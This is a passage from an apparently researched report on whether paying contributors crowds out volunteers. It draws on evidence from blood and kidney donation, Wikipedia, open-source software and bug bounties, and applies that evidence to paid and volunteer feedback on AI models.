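Goette and Stutzer (2019), in *Blood Donations and Incentives*, ran a much larger test with actual donations. In the summer of 2006, the Swiss Red Cross invited 11,320 people in the canton of Zurich who had given blood before and had never been rewarded for it. Some got only the usual letter, and others also got a postcard explaining the summer shortage. On some postcards, the Red Cross also offered a free cholesterol test worth 15 francs or a lottery ticket worth 5 francs. None of the donors knew they were part of a study.

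Goette and Stutzer describe the possible crowding out with a simple model. Suppose that giving blood is worth *v* to a donor and costs *c* in time and discomfort. Without a reward, the donor comes if *v* is greater than *c*. A reward worth *m* makes it easier to come, but it may also weaken the original motive so that only a fraction *h* remains. The donor now comes if

$$h\,v + m > c$$

The reward makes donating less attractive whenever (1 − *h*)*v* is greater than *m*. If a 5-franc ticket reduced donors' motive by a tenth, it would discourage people whose motive was worth more than 50 francs and encourage everyone else. The model predicts that the most dedicated donors will respond worst. If their motive doesn't recover, they will also give less after the reward ends.

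The lottery ticket raised the share of invited donors who came by 5.6 percentage points, from a base of 46 percent. The entire increase was among people who had ignored at least half of their last four invitations. The ticket raised their attendance by around 8 points, from about 30 percent. It had essentially no effect on regular donors. Crowding out may have canceled the ticket's appeal for them, or they may have had less reason to respond to a small prize. The cholesterol test had no clear effect on attendance, even though it was worth three times as much as the ticket.

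Over the next 15 months, people who had received the offer donated as often as those who had not. This is good evidence against lasting damage, but the Red Cross insisted on treating all visitors to a center alike, so people who came without having heard of the reward received it as a surprise. If a surprise gift also reduces later giving, donations could have fallen in both groups without the comparison showing it.

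### Gift cards and neighboring blood drives

In an American experiment with nearly 100,000 people, reported in *Rewarding Altruism?*, Lacetera, Macis and Slonim (2011) found that people who received a surprise reward were less likely to donate afterwards than those who received nothing. The researchers suspect that the gift weakened some people's motivation. Alternatively, donors may have learned that gifts exist and waited for the next one. Either way, the result is hard to reconcile with the drawing experiment of Lepper and colleagues, in which a surprise certificate did not reduce children's interest.

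More people donated when they knew about a reward in advance, and the effect grew with the reward's value. Some also brought others to donate, so counting only the invited donors would understate the effect. Donations dipped briefly after the offer ended because some people had changed the timing of their donations to get the reward, but the total effect was still positive.

Rewards also changed where people gave blood. *Will There Be Blood?* (Lacetera, Macis and Slonim, 2012) examined nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives. Drives with rewards collected more blood, but a substantial part of the increase came from donors who had left neighboring drives without rewards. More valuable rewards drew away more of these donors.

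Paying blood donors can produce a large gain at one drive but a smaller gain across the region, because some of those donors would otherwise have given at other drives. The same is true of AI feedback sites that draw on the same volunteers.

Italy's paid day off work for blood donors may be the most generous reward economists have studied in this field. In *Time for Blood*, Lacetera and Macis (2012) compared membership of the country's main donor association before and after the law that introduced the benefit. They found no fall in the number of donors, though some volunteers could have left and been replaced by others without changing the national total.

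### Why reviewers disagree

Niza and colleagues found seven eligible randomized experiments, with 93,328 participants, and could pool five of them. The pooled odds ratio for the effect of rewards on donation was 1.22, with a 95 percent interval from 0.91 to 1.63, and they concluded that incentives had no impact on the likelihood of donation. Mario Macis, who worked on the Italian and American studies, reached the opposite conclusion in a post for the World Bank. He and his coauthors counted 19 rewards tested in the field, and 18 of them raised donations.

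Much of this disagreement disappears when the odds ratio is converted into the share of people who donate. Odds are the number who donate divided by the number who don't, so Zurich's 46 percent corresponds to odds of 46 to 54, or 0.85. Multiplying by 1.22 gives odds of 1.04, which is a share of 51 percent. The pooled estimate thus implies an increase of about 5 percentage points, nearly the same as the lottery ticket's effect. At the ends of the interval, the share would be 44 or 58 percent. Niza and colleagues could not rule out that rewards do nothing or slightly reduce donations, but their best estimate agrees with Macis's.

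The reviewers also accepted different kinds of evidence. Niza and colleagues required random assignment and included the Gothenburg experiment, whose participants knew they were in a study of blood donation. Macis accepted studies without random assignment, such as the Italian one, but wanted real donations by people who didn't know they were being studied. Without random assignment, something else that changed when the reward was introduced could explain a change in donations. But people who feel observed may refuse money to look good.

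The two reviews also combined results differently. One counted 18 successes out of 19, which ignores the size and certainty of each effect. Niza and colleagues pooled the effects, which accounts for both but averages rewards as different as T-shirts and gift cards. They also left out two studies because they could not get usable data. In one of those studies, a lottery raised donations by about 9 percent among people who had rarely given.

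They concluded that rewards are inefficient, as Titmuss had argued, because they cost money and bring in no extra blood. That conclusion is too strong. The experiment didn't prove that rewards increase donations, but it also didn't rule out an increase of 5 points, which may well be worth the price of a lottery ticket.

Neither review settles how cash affects donations. Niza and colleagues classed only one of their five pooled studies as a test of cash, and the rewards that Macis counted were mostly small items such as gift cards and T-shirts, which organizers presented as thanks. In Lacetera and Macis's survey of 467 blood donors in an Italian town, *Do All Material Incentives for Prosocial Activities Backfire?* (2009), a substantial share said they would stop donating if they were given a small amount of cash (10 euros, according to Niza and colleagues). A voucher of the same value did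 not have this effect. But people don't always do what they say in surveys. Free health tests are among the most popular rewards in surveys, yet the cholesterol test in Zurich was the only reward on Macis's list that did not increase donations.

Experiments on paying donors are also hard to interpret because few donors are strictly unpaid. The Faculty Lounge's *New Paper* describes a 2026 survey of 13 countries in which officially unpaid donors nearly always receive something of value, such as a 60-euro cash "expense allowance" or extra points on a child's school exam. An experiment in such a country may compare a larger reward with a smaller one, which provides little evidence about the effect of introducing a reward. The Zurich donors provide better evidence of that effect because they had never been offered anything.

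### Coupons, plasma centers and gifts to others

The Red Cross in Flanders, Belgium, thanks blood donors with one coupon worth 1.50 euros and plasma donors with two. In *Small Quasi-Cash Rewards*, Bruers, Ooghe and Schokkaert (2025) tested the effect of giving plasma donors a third coupon at some centers. According to the trial's registration, *Small quasi-cash rewards for plasma donations* (2024), the researchers sorted 12 donation centers into groups of three similar centers. They randomly assigned one center in each group to carry on as before, one to mention the existing coupons in its newsletter for nine months, and one to do the same and also offer the extra coupon for six of those months.

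Mentioning the existing coupons raised monthly plasma donations by 4.6 percent, and the extra coupon raised them by another 7.1 percent. Blood donations at the centers fell by 3.3 percent, apparently because some donors switched to plasma. Total donations would still rise unless the centers normally collected more than about twice as many blood donations as plasma donations, but a hospital short of blood would be worse off.

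The 1.50 euros had an effect, which is surprising because the Israeli students in Gneezy and Rustichini's experiments did worse for tiny payments than for none. But the Belgian donors were already getting coupons, so the third one did not turn an unpaid act into a paid one. In a follow-up survey, people also said that they wanted to return the favor, or that they took the extra coupon as a sign that the Red Cross urgently needed plasma. A small reward may work well when it shows people that their help matters.

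Paying some people for plasma might also discourage others from giving blood for free. Canada allowed three paid plasma centers to open, and *The Introduction of Paid Plasma in Canada and the U.S* compares how blood donations changed in places with and without them. Unpaid donations did not fall, overall or among young people, and rose slightly. The same happened in American cities where paid centers opened. Three Canadian centers are a small sample, and companies may choose cities where donations are already growing. Still, this is the closest parallel in blood research to today's market for AI feedback, where volunteers vote on public sites while contractors do similar work for wages.

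*Matching-Gift Incentives and Blood Donation* (Charness, Cobo-Reyes and colleagues, 2025) tested a reward that went to someone other than the donor. Some blood drives in Granada, Spain, promised a charitable gift for children in developing countries each time someone came to donate. Across 344 drives and 21,888 participants, the promise raised donation rates by about 5 percent on average. Gifts of a day's or a week's worth of food worked best. People who had donated under the offer responded more strongly when they encountered it again.

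The Spanish experiment supports the idea behind the charity option in Gothenburg with a far larger sample. It shows that a gift to others can motivate people without raising doubts about why they came. But the Spanish donors could not take the money themselves, so the experiment does not show that a charity option repairs the harm of a cash offer.

Three Chinese provinces introduced an "honour" card that gives frequent blood donors benefits such as free bus travel and free hospital outpatient consultations. In *Impact of shifting blood donation policy from gift to honour model*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026) compared these provinces with 27 others from 2012 to 2018. They estimated that the card had raised donations by 3.55 percent by the end of the second year (95 percent interval 1.30 to 5.80) and by 7.70 percent by the end of the fifth (2.42 to 12.98).

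The longer-term result is uncertain because the figure for the fifth year depends on a single province. According to BMJ Group's *Findings from China show promise and could be applied in other countries*, Zhejiang introduced the card in 2014, Jiangsu in 2017 and Hebei in 2018, so only Zhejiang had used it for five years by the end of the study. It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the honor and how much from the free buses. Still, the card's results suggest that benefits can keep working for years, whereas most experiments last a few months.

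### Safety

Blood from paid donors has looked worse in studies that simply compare them with unpaid donors. Niza and colleagues cite two reviews that found more infections in paid donors' blood, and a Lithuanian study that found poorer blood among people giving for money for the first time. These comparisons support Titmuss's warning, but they can't separate the effect of payment from the effects of poverty and ill health among people who choose to sell blood.

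Experiments with small rewards have mostly found no harm to safety. Lacetera and colleagues found no increase in the share of ineligible donors when Red Cross drives offered rewards. In the American data that Niza and colleagues reviewed, blood banks rejected 0.12 percent of donations where they had advertised gift cards and 0.14 percent where they had not. Liu and colleagues found no significant change in the share of Chinese donors who passed the health screening.

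The exception is the cholesterol test in Zurich, which failed to bring in more usable blood and raised the share of rejected donations by about one percentage point. Goette and Stutzer call this a small negative selection effect in *Blood Donations and Incentives*, an earlier version of their study. People worried about their health have more use for a free test, so the reward probably appealed most to those whose blood was least likely to pass. Lottery tickets had no such effect.

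Titmuss worried mainly about new donors who needed money, and the experiments provide little evidence about them. The two studies of quality in Niza and colleagues' review both involved people who had given before, and a $5 gift card gives people little reason to lie. Rejection rates also count only the problems that screening catches, so they miss donors who lie about a risk and pass every test.

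Organizers can also remove the reason to lie about illness by rewarding everyone who turns up, whether or not they can give. Macis points out that most of the rewards in the field studies worked this way, so a donor who admitted to a risky illness still received the reward. If the commercial blood banks of the 1960s had done this, they would have attracted just as many sick people but given them less reason to hide their illness.

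Organizations that pay cash for donations, as is often done for plasma, rely on technology to keep them safe. Manufacturers can destroy viruses while they separate plasma from the rest of the blood. Laboratories can now also test blood for hepatitis and HIV, though Macis notes that such advances are not widely available in poor countries. The safety argument for unpaid donation was strongest when the only safeguard was what donors said about their own health.

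### Blood can be tested, but opinions cannot

The finding that rewards do little damage to safety comes from blood banks that can check what they receive, so it applies poorly to feedback about opinions. If someone reports that one answer felt more respectful than another, there is no equivalent of a blood test to check whether the report is honest, and disagreement with other voters doesn't prove dishonesty.

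The approach of rewarding blood donors for turning up applies only partly to AI feedback. A flat payment for each comparison gives contributors no reason to prefer one answer over the other, just as a gift card for every visitor gives donors no reason to hide an illness. But it does give contributors a reason to hurry. Blood donors have no similar temptation, since the quality of their blood doesn't depend on how committed they are. Research on blood donation therefore provides almost no evidence about how payment affects the care people take.

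The results on quantity are a better guide, but annotators can contribute far more often than blood donors. Swedish blood banks ask donors to give three or four times a year, so a newcomer who wants money can supply only a little more than a volunteer. An annotator can submit hundreds of judgments in a week, so a small number of people who came for the money could soon provide most of the data, even if payment drove no volunteers away.

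Titmuss could also assume that volunteer blood donors had nothing to gain by lying. That assumption is less safe for people who volunteer feedback on AI, who may want a favorite company's model to win or may vote for answers that flatter a political party. Not paying them would not remove these motives, and the damage would be harder to notice than the harm from infected blood, which made patients ill.

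## Does compensating kidney donors drive out unpaid ones?

The evidence suggests that paying kidney donors replaces some gifts from relatives but does not reduce the total number of transplants. This evidence comes mainly from Iran, the only country with a legal market in kidneys, and from laws elsewhere that cover donors' costs or reward them in other ways. No one has run large experiments with kidney donors like those with blood donors. The two kinds of donation also differ, since a person can give blood for decades but can give a kidney only once, in an operation that means weeks away from work and kills about 3 donors in 10,000.

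### Payment, reimbursement and priority

England reimburses living donors for lost earnings and other expenses, up to £5,000, so that donating leaves them neither richer nor poorer. *A fair exchange* (Rodger and Venter, 2023) proposes paying £35,000 to any donor who asks for it. The National Health Service would be the only buyer and would still allocate kidneys by medical need. A third approach, which Israel uses, is to move donors up the waiting list if they ever need an organ themselves. This priority has no cash value, and people who stay healthy never use it.

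### Why a kidney is different from a pint of blood

In Goette and Stutzer's model of blood donation, a reward adds money but may weaken the original motive. The model gives different results when donating requires a large sacrifice. Suppose that giving a kidney to a stranger imposes a burden equivalent to $40,000 in lost income, pain and risk, and that helping is worth $45,000 to the donor, so they donate. If an offer of $5,000 makes helping worth a quarter less to them, the total value of donating, including the payment, falls to $38,750 and they don't donate. But an offer of $50,000 would be enough even if they no longer cared about helping. A large payment can therefore change who donates, but it is unlikely to reduce the number of donors unless it adds a new deterrent, such as shame.

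Most living kidney donors also know the recipient. Only about 3 percent of living donations in the United States go to strangers, according to Arnold's *How Much Is Your Kidney Worth?* A wife who would give her husband a kidney is unlikely to change her mind because donors are offered a few thousand dollars, but she may well change it if he can get a kidney from someone else.

Money may also increase donations less when the sacrifice is greater. Lacetera, Macis and Stith found that American laws giving donors paid leave increased donations of bone marrow but not of kidneys.

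### Iran's market

Since 1988, Iranians have been able to legally sell a kidney to an unrelated patient. A charity matches the two, and they negotiate a price. The government adds a small reward, called the "gift of altruism", and a year of health insurance. In August 2017, the official price cap was 180 million rials ($4,700), though pairs could privately agree on more.

Iran's waiting list for kidneys disappeared within about a decade, although patients may still wait months for a match. Ahad Ghods and Shekoufeh Savaj, two Iranian doctors, counted 19,609 kidney transplants by the end of 2005. Of those kidneys, 15,365 came from living donors unrelated to the patient, 3,421 from relatives and 823 from people who had died.

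The market has since shrunk. Iran legalized donation after brain death in 2000, and the share of kidneys from unrelated living donors fell from 86 percent that year to 69 percent in 2010, according to Moghaddasi Kelishomi and Sgroi (2021), in *A field study of donor behavior in the Iranian kidney market*. Unrelated donors gave 1,577 kidneys in 2010. In 2017 all living donors, including relatives, gave 931, and about 60 percent of transplanted kidneys came from the dead. (Other researchers put the share from deceased donors at only 10 percent, which is hard to reconcile with these national figures.)

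Moghaddasi Kelishomi and Sgroi interviewed 215 people in Tehran who had sold a kidney or registered to do so. Their households earned an average of 15.2 million rials a month, compared with a national average of 37.3 million. Only 5.5 percent owned a home, compared with 64 percent of the population. The price cap equaled about a year of their household income, and most were selling to get out of financial trouble.

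They don't seem to have acted rashly. When offered a choice between money now and more money in two weeks, they were much more patient than the average Iranian. They were also less willing to gamble. However, the researchers paid them according to their answers, while the national figures come from unpaid telephone interviews, so the difference in method may explain some of the gap.

Money did not entirely replace generosity. People who signed a form to donate their organs after death were more likely to go through with selling a kidney than those who refused. Only 26 people in the study changed their minds about selling, so this result is tentative.

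Paid donors often regretted how their donations had gone. In *Coercion, dissatisfaction, and social stigma*, Fry-Revere, Chen and colleagues (2018) found no one who had been forced by others to donate, but 68 percent of the paid donors they interviewed had felt pressured by extreme poverty or family problems. Only 27 percent said they were satisfied, and 84 percent feared stigma.

### Did payment drive out relatives?

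The Kidney Foundation in Mashhad, Iran's second-largest city, has unusually detailed records of what patients pay. Its files on 436 pairs of donors and patients from 2011 to 2018 include very few unpaid donations. Five donors were close relatives of the patient and still took money, though about $870 less than strangers did. At first sight, this looks like crowding out.

But patients go to the foundation when they have no relative willing to donate, so its files probably omit most families in which a relative donated for free. Donations to strangers are also rare without a market. Arnold reports that 300 to 400 Americans a year donate a kidney to a stranger. At that rate, a city of roughly Mashhad's size, 3 million people, would have about three such donors a year.

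Relatives may also donate less often without becoming less generous. Suppose a man needs a kidney and his sister would give him one. If he can buy a kidney within months, he may prefer not to ask her. She is as willing as before, he still gets his transplant, and she avoids an operation. Her motive has weakened only if she would now refuse even with no seller available, and the Mashhad records can't show whether relatives would.

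Evidence from other countries that banned the trade fits this explanation. Jackson, Haugen and Segev (2022), in *Kidneys for Sale*, report that unpaid living donation rose in Israel after the government made organ brokering a crime, and in Pakistan after a ban on commercial transplants. If a market had destroyed the willingness to give, donations should not have recovered so well. Donation after death has also grown in Iran, which shows that families still agree to donate while others sell.

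Stigma is the best reason to suspect some real crowding out in Iran. If neighbors assume that anyone missing a kidney sold it, someone who gave one to a stranger gets less credit. Bénabou and Tirole's model describes this effect, in which payment makes giving weaker evidence of generosity. It could discourage unpaid donors regardless of how many kidneys are for sale.

### Twenty-three reimbursement programs

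Siddique, Apte and colleagues, in *Impact of country reimbursement programs on living kidney donations*, compared 109 countries from 2000 to 2016. In 23 of them, donors could recover costs such as travel, accommodation, lost income and childcare. The researchers asked whether living donations rose more after a country introduced such a program than they did over the same years in countries without one. In simplified form, their model is

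$$\log E(Y_{it}) = \beta R_{it} + \gamma X_{it} + c_i + d_t$$

Here *Y* is the number of living donors in country *i* and year *t*, and *R* is 1 if the country has a program and 0 otherwise. *X* is other influences, such as national income and the number of deceased donors. The last two terms account for lasting differences between countries and for worldwide trends. With *β* at 0.156, a program multiplies donations by *e*^0.156, or about 1.17, which is the 17 percent increase that George Mason University's *Study* announced.

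That figure is the highest of five estimates. It excludes Iran, where donors can earn a profit, and India, which has a history of exploiting donors. The other four estimates range from about 5 to 16 percent, depending on which other factors the model includes.

The effect is less certain than it appears from these numbers. Twelve of the 23 countries had a program for the whole period, so the researchers couldn't compare them before and after it began. The researchers found no information on 24 other countries and assumed they had no program. They found no effect in countries with output above $50,000 per person, but that group included only 11 countries.

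Siddique, Ortiz and colleagues (2019) presented an earlier version, *Do Reimbursement Programs Increase The Number Of Living Organ Donations?*, which found nearly the opposite pattern, with an effect in rich and middle-income countries and none in poor ones. Because the result reversed, it probably depends heavily on how the researchers sorted the countries. Studies of American states have mostly found no effect of tax deductions or paid leave on kidney donation. Still, none of this work suggests that covering costs drives donors away.

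### Israel's priority rule

Under a 2008 Israeli law, people who need a transplant get some priority if they registered as organ donors at least three years before joining the waiting list. Those who have given a kidney to a stranger, or whose close relative donated organs after death, get more priority. The three-year wait stops people from gaining priority by registering only once they are ill.

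Registrations and actual donations both rose after the government publicized the law. Avraham Stoler and colleagues found that the share of families who agreed to donate a dead relative's organs rose from 45 percent between 1998 and 2010 to 55 percent between 2011 and 2015. Israel never presumed consent, so the increase came from families who said yes. But the comparison doesn't include a similar country without the rule, and the publicity alone could have persuaded some families.

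The rule also rewards people for a promise they may not keep. Israel's donor card let signers make donation conditional on a clergyman's approval after their death, so someone could gain priority without intending to donate.

Donations by living people rose much more. Jackson and colleagues report a 339 percent increase in altruistic living donation in the decade after the ban on brokering. The same law introduced the ban, the priority rule and payments for donors' lost earnings, and a religious charity began recruiting donors around the same time, so it's impossible to say how much of the increase came from the priority rule.

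### Who exploits whom?

Critics of payment argue that it takes advantage of people with few choices. Gabriel Danovitch, a retired kidney specialist, told Arnold that a desperate person might sell a kidney only for the money, and might hide an illness to do so. Aftercare can also be poor. In a program that paid donors in the Philippines until 2008, 78 percent never had a follow-up visit, according to Jackson and colleagues.

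Supporters answer that a ban on payment takes an option away from poor people without making them less poor. Rodger and Venter add that everyone else involved already benefits. Surgeons and nurses earn a salary and the patient gets a kidney, while the donor takes a risk and gets nothing. On this view, relying on unpaid donors is itself exploitation. A ban also harms patients. Elaine Perlman, who gave a kidney to a stranger and now campaigns for compensation, points to the nearly 5,000 Americans who die each year while waiting for a kidney.

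The philosopher Andreas Brøgger Albertsen argues that even if a poor donor understands the risks and chooses freely, it reflects badly on a society if selling a kidney is the best help it offers. The bioethicist Rosamond Rhodes sees no reason to judge what paid donors want the money for, and told Arnold that "People's motivations are their own business". That defends the donor's choice but doesn't answer Albertsen's objection to a society that leaves the donor with so few other options.

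Rodger and Venter cite an American survey by Halpern and colleagues in which payment made people more willing to donate by about the same amount at every income level. But Iran's actual donors are mostly poor, and their behavior is better evidence than answers to a hypothetical question. A higher price would give them a fairer deal but also make the offer harder to refuse, so changing the amount can't satisfy critics who object both that the price is too low and that the money is too tempting. Good medical care after donation and a delay before payment would do more to protect donors.

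### The End Kidney Deaths Act

The *End Kidney Deaths Act* (2025), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would delay payment in this way. Anyone who gives a kidney to a stranger would get a tax credit of $10,000 a year for five years, and people who owe less tax than that would get the difference in cash. American law forbids giving anything of value for an organ, but under the bill the credit wouldn't count as something of value.

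To qualify under the bill, a donor must not know who will receive the kidney, or who will receive any other organ in connection with the donation. This excludes a wife who gives to a stranger so that her husband gets a kidney in exchange. Danovitch fears that relatives will wait for a paid stranger to donate. That seems unlikely while patients wait years for a kidney, but would become more likely if the bill shortened the wait.

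The office of Congresswoman Nicole Malliotakis (2025), who sponsors the bill, expects it to save up to 100,000 people. The credit would cover ten years of donations, so reaching that number would take about 10,000 donors a year, nearly 30 times as many as now donate to strangers. Iran's market, scaled up to the American population, would have produced about 7,000 donors in 2010.

The bill has made little progress. It had 47 cosponsors but was still in committee on July 6, 2026, according to the American Nephrology Nurses Association's *119th Congress Legislative Tracking Chart* (2026), and there is no sign of a vote since. It will expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027. The Senate has passed a more modest bill, the Living Donor Protection Act, which would protect donors' insurance and medical leave without paying them, according to the PKD Foundation (2026), a kidney disease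 charity.

### Covering costs or setting a price

Whether a payment is a reimbursement or a price depends on how the payer sets the amount, not on its size. Under reimbursement, a donor who loses $900 in wages gets $900 and makes no profit. A price is the same for everyone, so people with low costs make a profit. The two amounts can be similar. *Eliminating financial disincentives to living kidney donation* estimates a donor's full costs at about $45,000, roughly what other researchers have proposed as compensation.

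The same distinction applies to AI feedback. Suppose a nurse takes an afternoon off to review a chatbot's medical answers. If the developer covers her lost wages and childcare, she gains nothing by hurrying, and people who don't care about the work have no reason to join. If it pays $2 per answer instead, she earns more by rushing through them, and someone who clicks at random can earn more than she does.

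Time is harder to classify. Most people who compare chatbots in the evening lose no wages, so paying for their time amounts to setting a price on it. Reimbursing everyone at their usual hourly rate would pay a lawyer far more than a student for the same opinion. Casual votes cost almost nothing to give, so covering costs is unlikely to bring in many more of them. It could do more for long expert reviews and public panels, where people with small children or hourly jobs might otherwise be unable to afford to take part.

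## Does money displace volunteers in encyclopedias, open-source software and online reviews?

Money has seldom driven volunteers out of online projects in large numbers, but it has led some of them to do less, and badly designed rewards have brought some projects many worthless submissions. These projects resemble AI feedback more closely than blood donation does, because contributors supply information that ranges from excellent to useless and can do so many times a day. But other people can usually see who wrote what, if only under a pseudonym, so reputation matters more than it does for someone who compares chatbots alone at home. Mistakes are also easier to catch than in AI feedback, since a programmer can run a piece of code but nobody can check which of two answers a voter really liked.

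### Awards on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's editors work for free, and most new ones soon leave. Gallus (2017), in *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, tested whether an award with no money attached would keep them. Each month from September 2012 to July 2013, a script identified the approximately 3,000 people who had just started editing articles on the German-language Wikipedia and kept those who had edited at least twice over at least five days. Gallus then removed vandals, advertisers and duplicate accounts by hand and drew 150 people at random from the roughly 370 who remained.

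The winners found a picture of an edelweiss and a message on their discussion page, and their pseudonyms appeared on a public list. The other newcomers had no way of knowing that anyone had considered them. Over the 11 months, the share who were still active was as follows:

| Period after the award | Award (1,617 editors) | No award (2,390 editors) |
|---|---|---|
| First month | 42% | 35% |
| First quarter | 52% | 47% |
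| Second quarter | 34% | 31% |
| Third quarter | 27% | 24% |
| Fourth quarter | 26% | 23% |
| Fifth quarter | 21% | 20% |

Only the last difference could easily be due to chance. Winners were also more likely to join discussions with other editors (19 percent against 13 percent in the first month), and several wrote that they were happy someone had noticed their work. Few seem to have wanted to show off, since only about 6 percent copied the award to their personal page.

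Some winners received a second or third award later, which may have prolonged the effect. Gallus measured whether people kept editing, but not how well they edited. She also warns against trusting a single surprising experiment. By her calculation, a reader who thought the idea had a 10 percent chance of being true should raise that to 69 percent after seeing the results.

Almost no newcomers could have edited in order to win the award, so it was more like the surprise certificate in the nursery school experiment than a wage. Gallus deliberately excluded money, so her results don't show what a cash prize would have done. To find out, the organizers of a cash contest would have to follow both entrants and ordinary editors for months after awarding the prizes, because counting the articles entered would miss anyone who lost interest afterwards.

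Money reaches Wikipedia mainly through companies and public figures who pay someone to write about them. Since 2014 the site's terms of use have required these writers to disclose who pays them. In 2015 volunteers on the English-language site blocked 381 accounts in a ring that charged businesses for creating and protecting articles. The main harm from paid editing is bias, and the volunteers who stay have to spend time finding it. The equivalent in AI feedback would be a company paying people to vote for its own model on a public comparison site.

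### Sponsored programmers

Much open-source software, whose code anyone may use and change, is hosted on the website GitHub. In May 2019 GitHub introduced Sponsors, which lets companies and individuals pay programmers for open-source work. The payments have since passed $100 million, according to GitHub's *$100 million for open source*.

Conti, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Innovation in Open Source*, followed about 100,000 programmers and found that the prospect of being paid and actually being paid had opposite effects. After a sponsorship program launched, programmers who signed up for it created 54 percent more new projects, relative to similar programmers who did not sign up. But after receiving a first sponsorship, programmers started 16 percent fewer new projects than those who had signed up and never received one. They also reported fewer problems in code, which helps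 other programmers, but changed code about as often as before.

The estimated gain from signing up is probably too large. Conti and colleagues did not know when each person joined, so they treated everyone who had joined by June 2022 as affected from May 2019. If someone became prolific in 2020 and joined in 2021 because they now had work to sponsor, their increase in output would wrongly count as an effect of the program.

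Conti and colleagues interpret the drop after the first payment as crowding out, but it could also come from what many programmers promise their sponsors in return, such as an hour of advice or priority for the problems a sponsor wants fixed. Keeping these promises leaves programmers less time for new projects, even if they enjoy the work as much as ever. The amount of money seems to matter little. GitHub at first matched sponsors' payments for a year, up to $5,000, and the drop did not deepen when the matching ended.

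Medappa and Tunc found in *Sponsorship Funding in Open-Source Software* that sponsorship increased maintenance, the less rewarding work of keeping existing software in order. It left the creation of new software largely unchanged, except among the programmers most involved in the community, who created less. Sponsored programmers also asked and answered fewer questions on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another, so part of the gain on GitHub was effort displaced from there.

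In a survey reported in *Who, What, Why and How?* (2021), half of the maintainers of sponsored projects said sponsorship motivated them fully or a great deal, and 22.5 percent said it did not motivate them at all. Sponsored programmers did less of some unpaid work and about as much or more of the rest. A comparison site that paid its most active voters might likewise get more votes but fewer unpaid contributions of other kinds, such as written comments or help for newcomers.

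### Employees beside volunteers

Companies also assign employees to open-source projects, where they work on the same code as volunteers. *How Are Paid and Volunteer Open Source Developers Different?* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) studied 4,117 contributors to the programming language Rust over 11 years. In the core group, which made 80 percent of all changes, the median employee made 10.5 changes a month and the median volunteer made 4.4. Volunteers still outnumbered employees in this group by 217 to 55.

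Employees also stayed longer, with odds of contributing for at least three years almost five times those of volunteers who had started in a similar way. Pay may not be the reason, since two volunteers whom Zhang and colleagues surveyed pointed out that companies tend to hire people who are already committed.

The Rust figures don't show whether volunteers left as companies arrived. *Systematic Literature Review of Commercial Participation in Open Source Software* (2024) links growing company participation to fewer new volunteers, but also cites evidence that companies can attract volunteers when they act as collaborators. This suggests volunteers care about who controls a project as well as who gets paid. In November 2021, Rust's entire moderation team resigned because it believed the project's leaders answered to no one. Around the same time, members were complaining about Amazon's influence.

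*Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software* (Omidmand and Nosratabadi, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on motives, pooling 41 studies of open-source software and similar projects. It found no sign that money crowds out enjoyment. If money did, people who are paid or who value money should report enjoying the work less, and enjoyment should matter less for effort wherever money is offered.

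That is reassuring but not conclusive, because the studies mostly compare different people rather than the same person before and after being paid. A programmer could enjoy the work less once it became a job and still enjoy it more than most volunteers do. Surveys of contributors also miss anyone who quit over payment. Omidmand and Nosratabadi found that every motive was at least as closely related to people's plans to continue as to the work they did, which is a reason to be wary of surveys that ask volunteers how they would respond to money.

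### The Debian dispute

Payment did set off a revolt in one case, that of Debian, a free operating system. In 2006 about a thousand developers maintained it, nearly all of them unpaid for the work. That September the project's leader, Anthony Towns, and other prominent members set up an outside group called Dunc-Tank to collect donations. According to the *Announcement of Dunc-Tank.org*, the group wanted to pay the two release managers, Steve Langasek and Andreas Barth, to work full-time for a month each, so that the next version, "etch", would come out on December 4. The donation page mentioned $6,000 for each.

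Seventeen people, some of whom held important posts in Debian, signed a protest. Jaspert, Schmehl and colleagues (2006) wrote in *Position Statement to the Dunc-Tanc "experiment"* that members had left, abandoned software they looked after, or cut back on security and administration. The project's weekly newsletter no longer came out every week. The signers accepted that companies had paid people to work on Debian for years. They objected that people at the top of the project had become employers within it, paying two members while expecting everyone else to do the remaining work for free.

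Other members did not mind the payments. One developer replied in *Re: Position Statement to the Dunc-Tanc "experiment"* (2006) that other people's pay did not affect their own work or make them "second class". Debian's *Results for General Resolution* (2006) records that members voted in October not to object to the experiment.

Some opponents protested by working harder. They started a rival effort, Dunc-Bank, and searched so thoroughly for bugs that Debian would have to delay the release to fix them. Towns told the journalist Liz Tay (2007) that the number of serious bugs still fell from 200 to 100 during Langasek's month, and then to between 50 and 75 during Barth's. Towns thought the protesters had improved etch.

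Debian released etch late, in April 2007. According to Byfield's *Dunc-Tank continues to make splash*, Barth wrote that "some people who used to do good work reduced their involvement drastically", but attributed the delay to the usual critical bugs. So two people did more work because of the money, and some of the others did less or left. Nobody measured how much work the project lost, and the claims about it come mostly from people who had taken a side.

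Paid work later became normal in Debian. The company Freexian has paid contributors to keep old versions secure since 2014, according to its *Debian Long Term Support*. Gupta and Sánchez (2023) found in *Analysis of the Debian Developer Survey (2022)* that half of 224 developers were paid for some of their work and 49 percent were paid for none. Most supported paying existing contributors, but very few wanted to hire outsiders. However, Freexian sponsored the survey, and only 22 percent of Debian's developers completed it.

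The dispute suggests that an AI project would run the greatest risk by paying a few of its own volunteers for work that the rest did for free. A company hiring its own contractors and leaving the volunteers alone is closer to what Debian's protesters had tolerated for years.

### Rewards for strangers

Rewards for outsiders can change what a project's regulars do, even if nobody offers the regulars anything. In November 2013 the Internet Bug Bounty, a program that Microsoft, Facebook and the security company HackerOne had started, began to pay $500 to $5,000 for previously unknown security flaws in the programming language Python. Python's maintainers, the core members who run the project, judged the reports and did not claim rewards themselves. Zhou, Hui and Kwon (2026), in *Incentivizing Crowds and Intergroup Spillovers*, compared them with the maintainers of Java, a language outside the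 program. The average maintainer filed this many reports a month:

| | Before the bounty | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python: bugs | 0.50 | 0.36 | −29% |
| Python: proposed improvements | 0.42 | 0.32 | −23% |
| Java: bugs | 1.52 | 1.45 | −4% |
| Java: proposed improvements | 0.43 | 0.51 | +19% |

The project as a whole received fewer proposals for improvements, which the bounty did not cover, so the fall in maintainers' bug reports was not harmless even if outsiders simply found the bugs first. Zhou and colleagues think this likely happened because maintainers get ideas for improvements while they hunt for bugs. They found no clear decline in the quality of the reports, and the results did not suggest that maintainers had lost interest in Python. These volunteers did less because they had less to find and learn from, a drawback of payment that none of the psychological theories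 of crowding out predicts.

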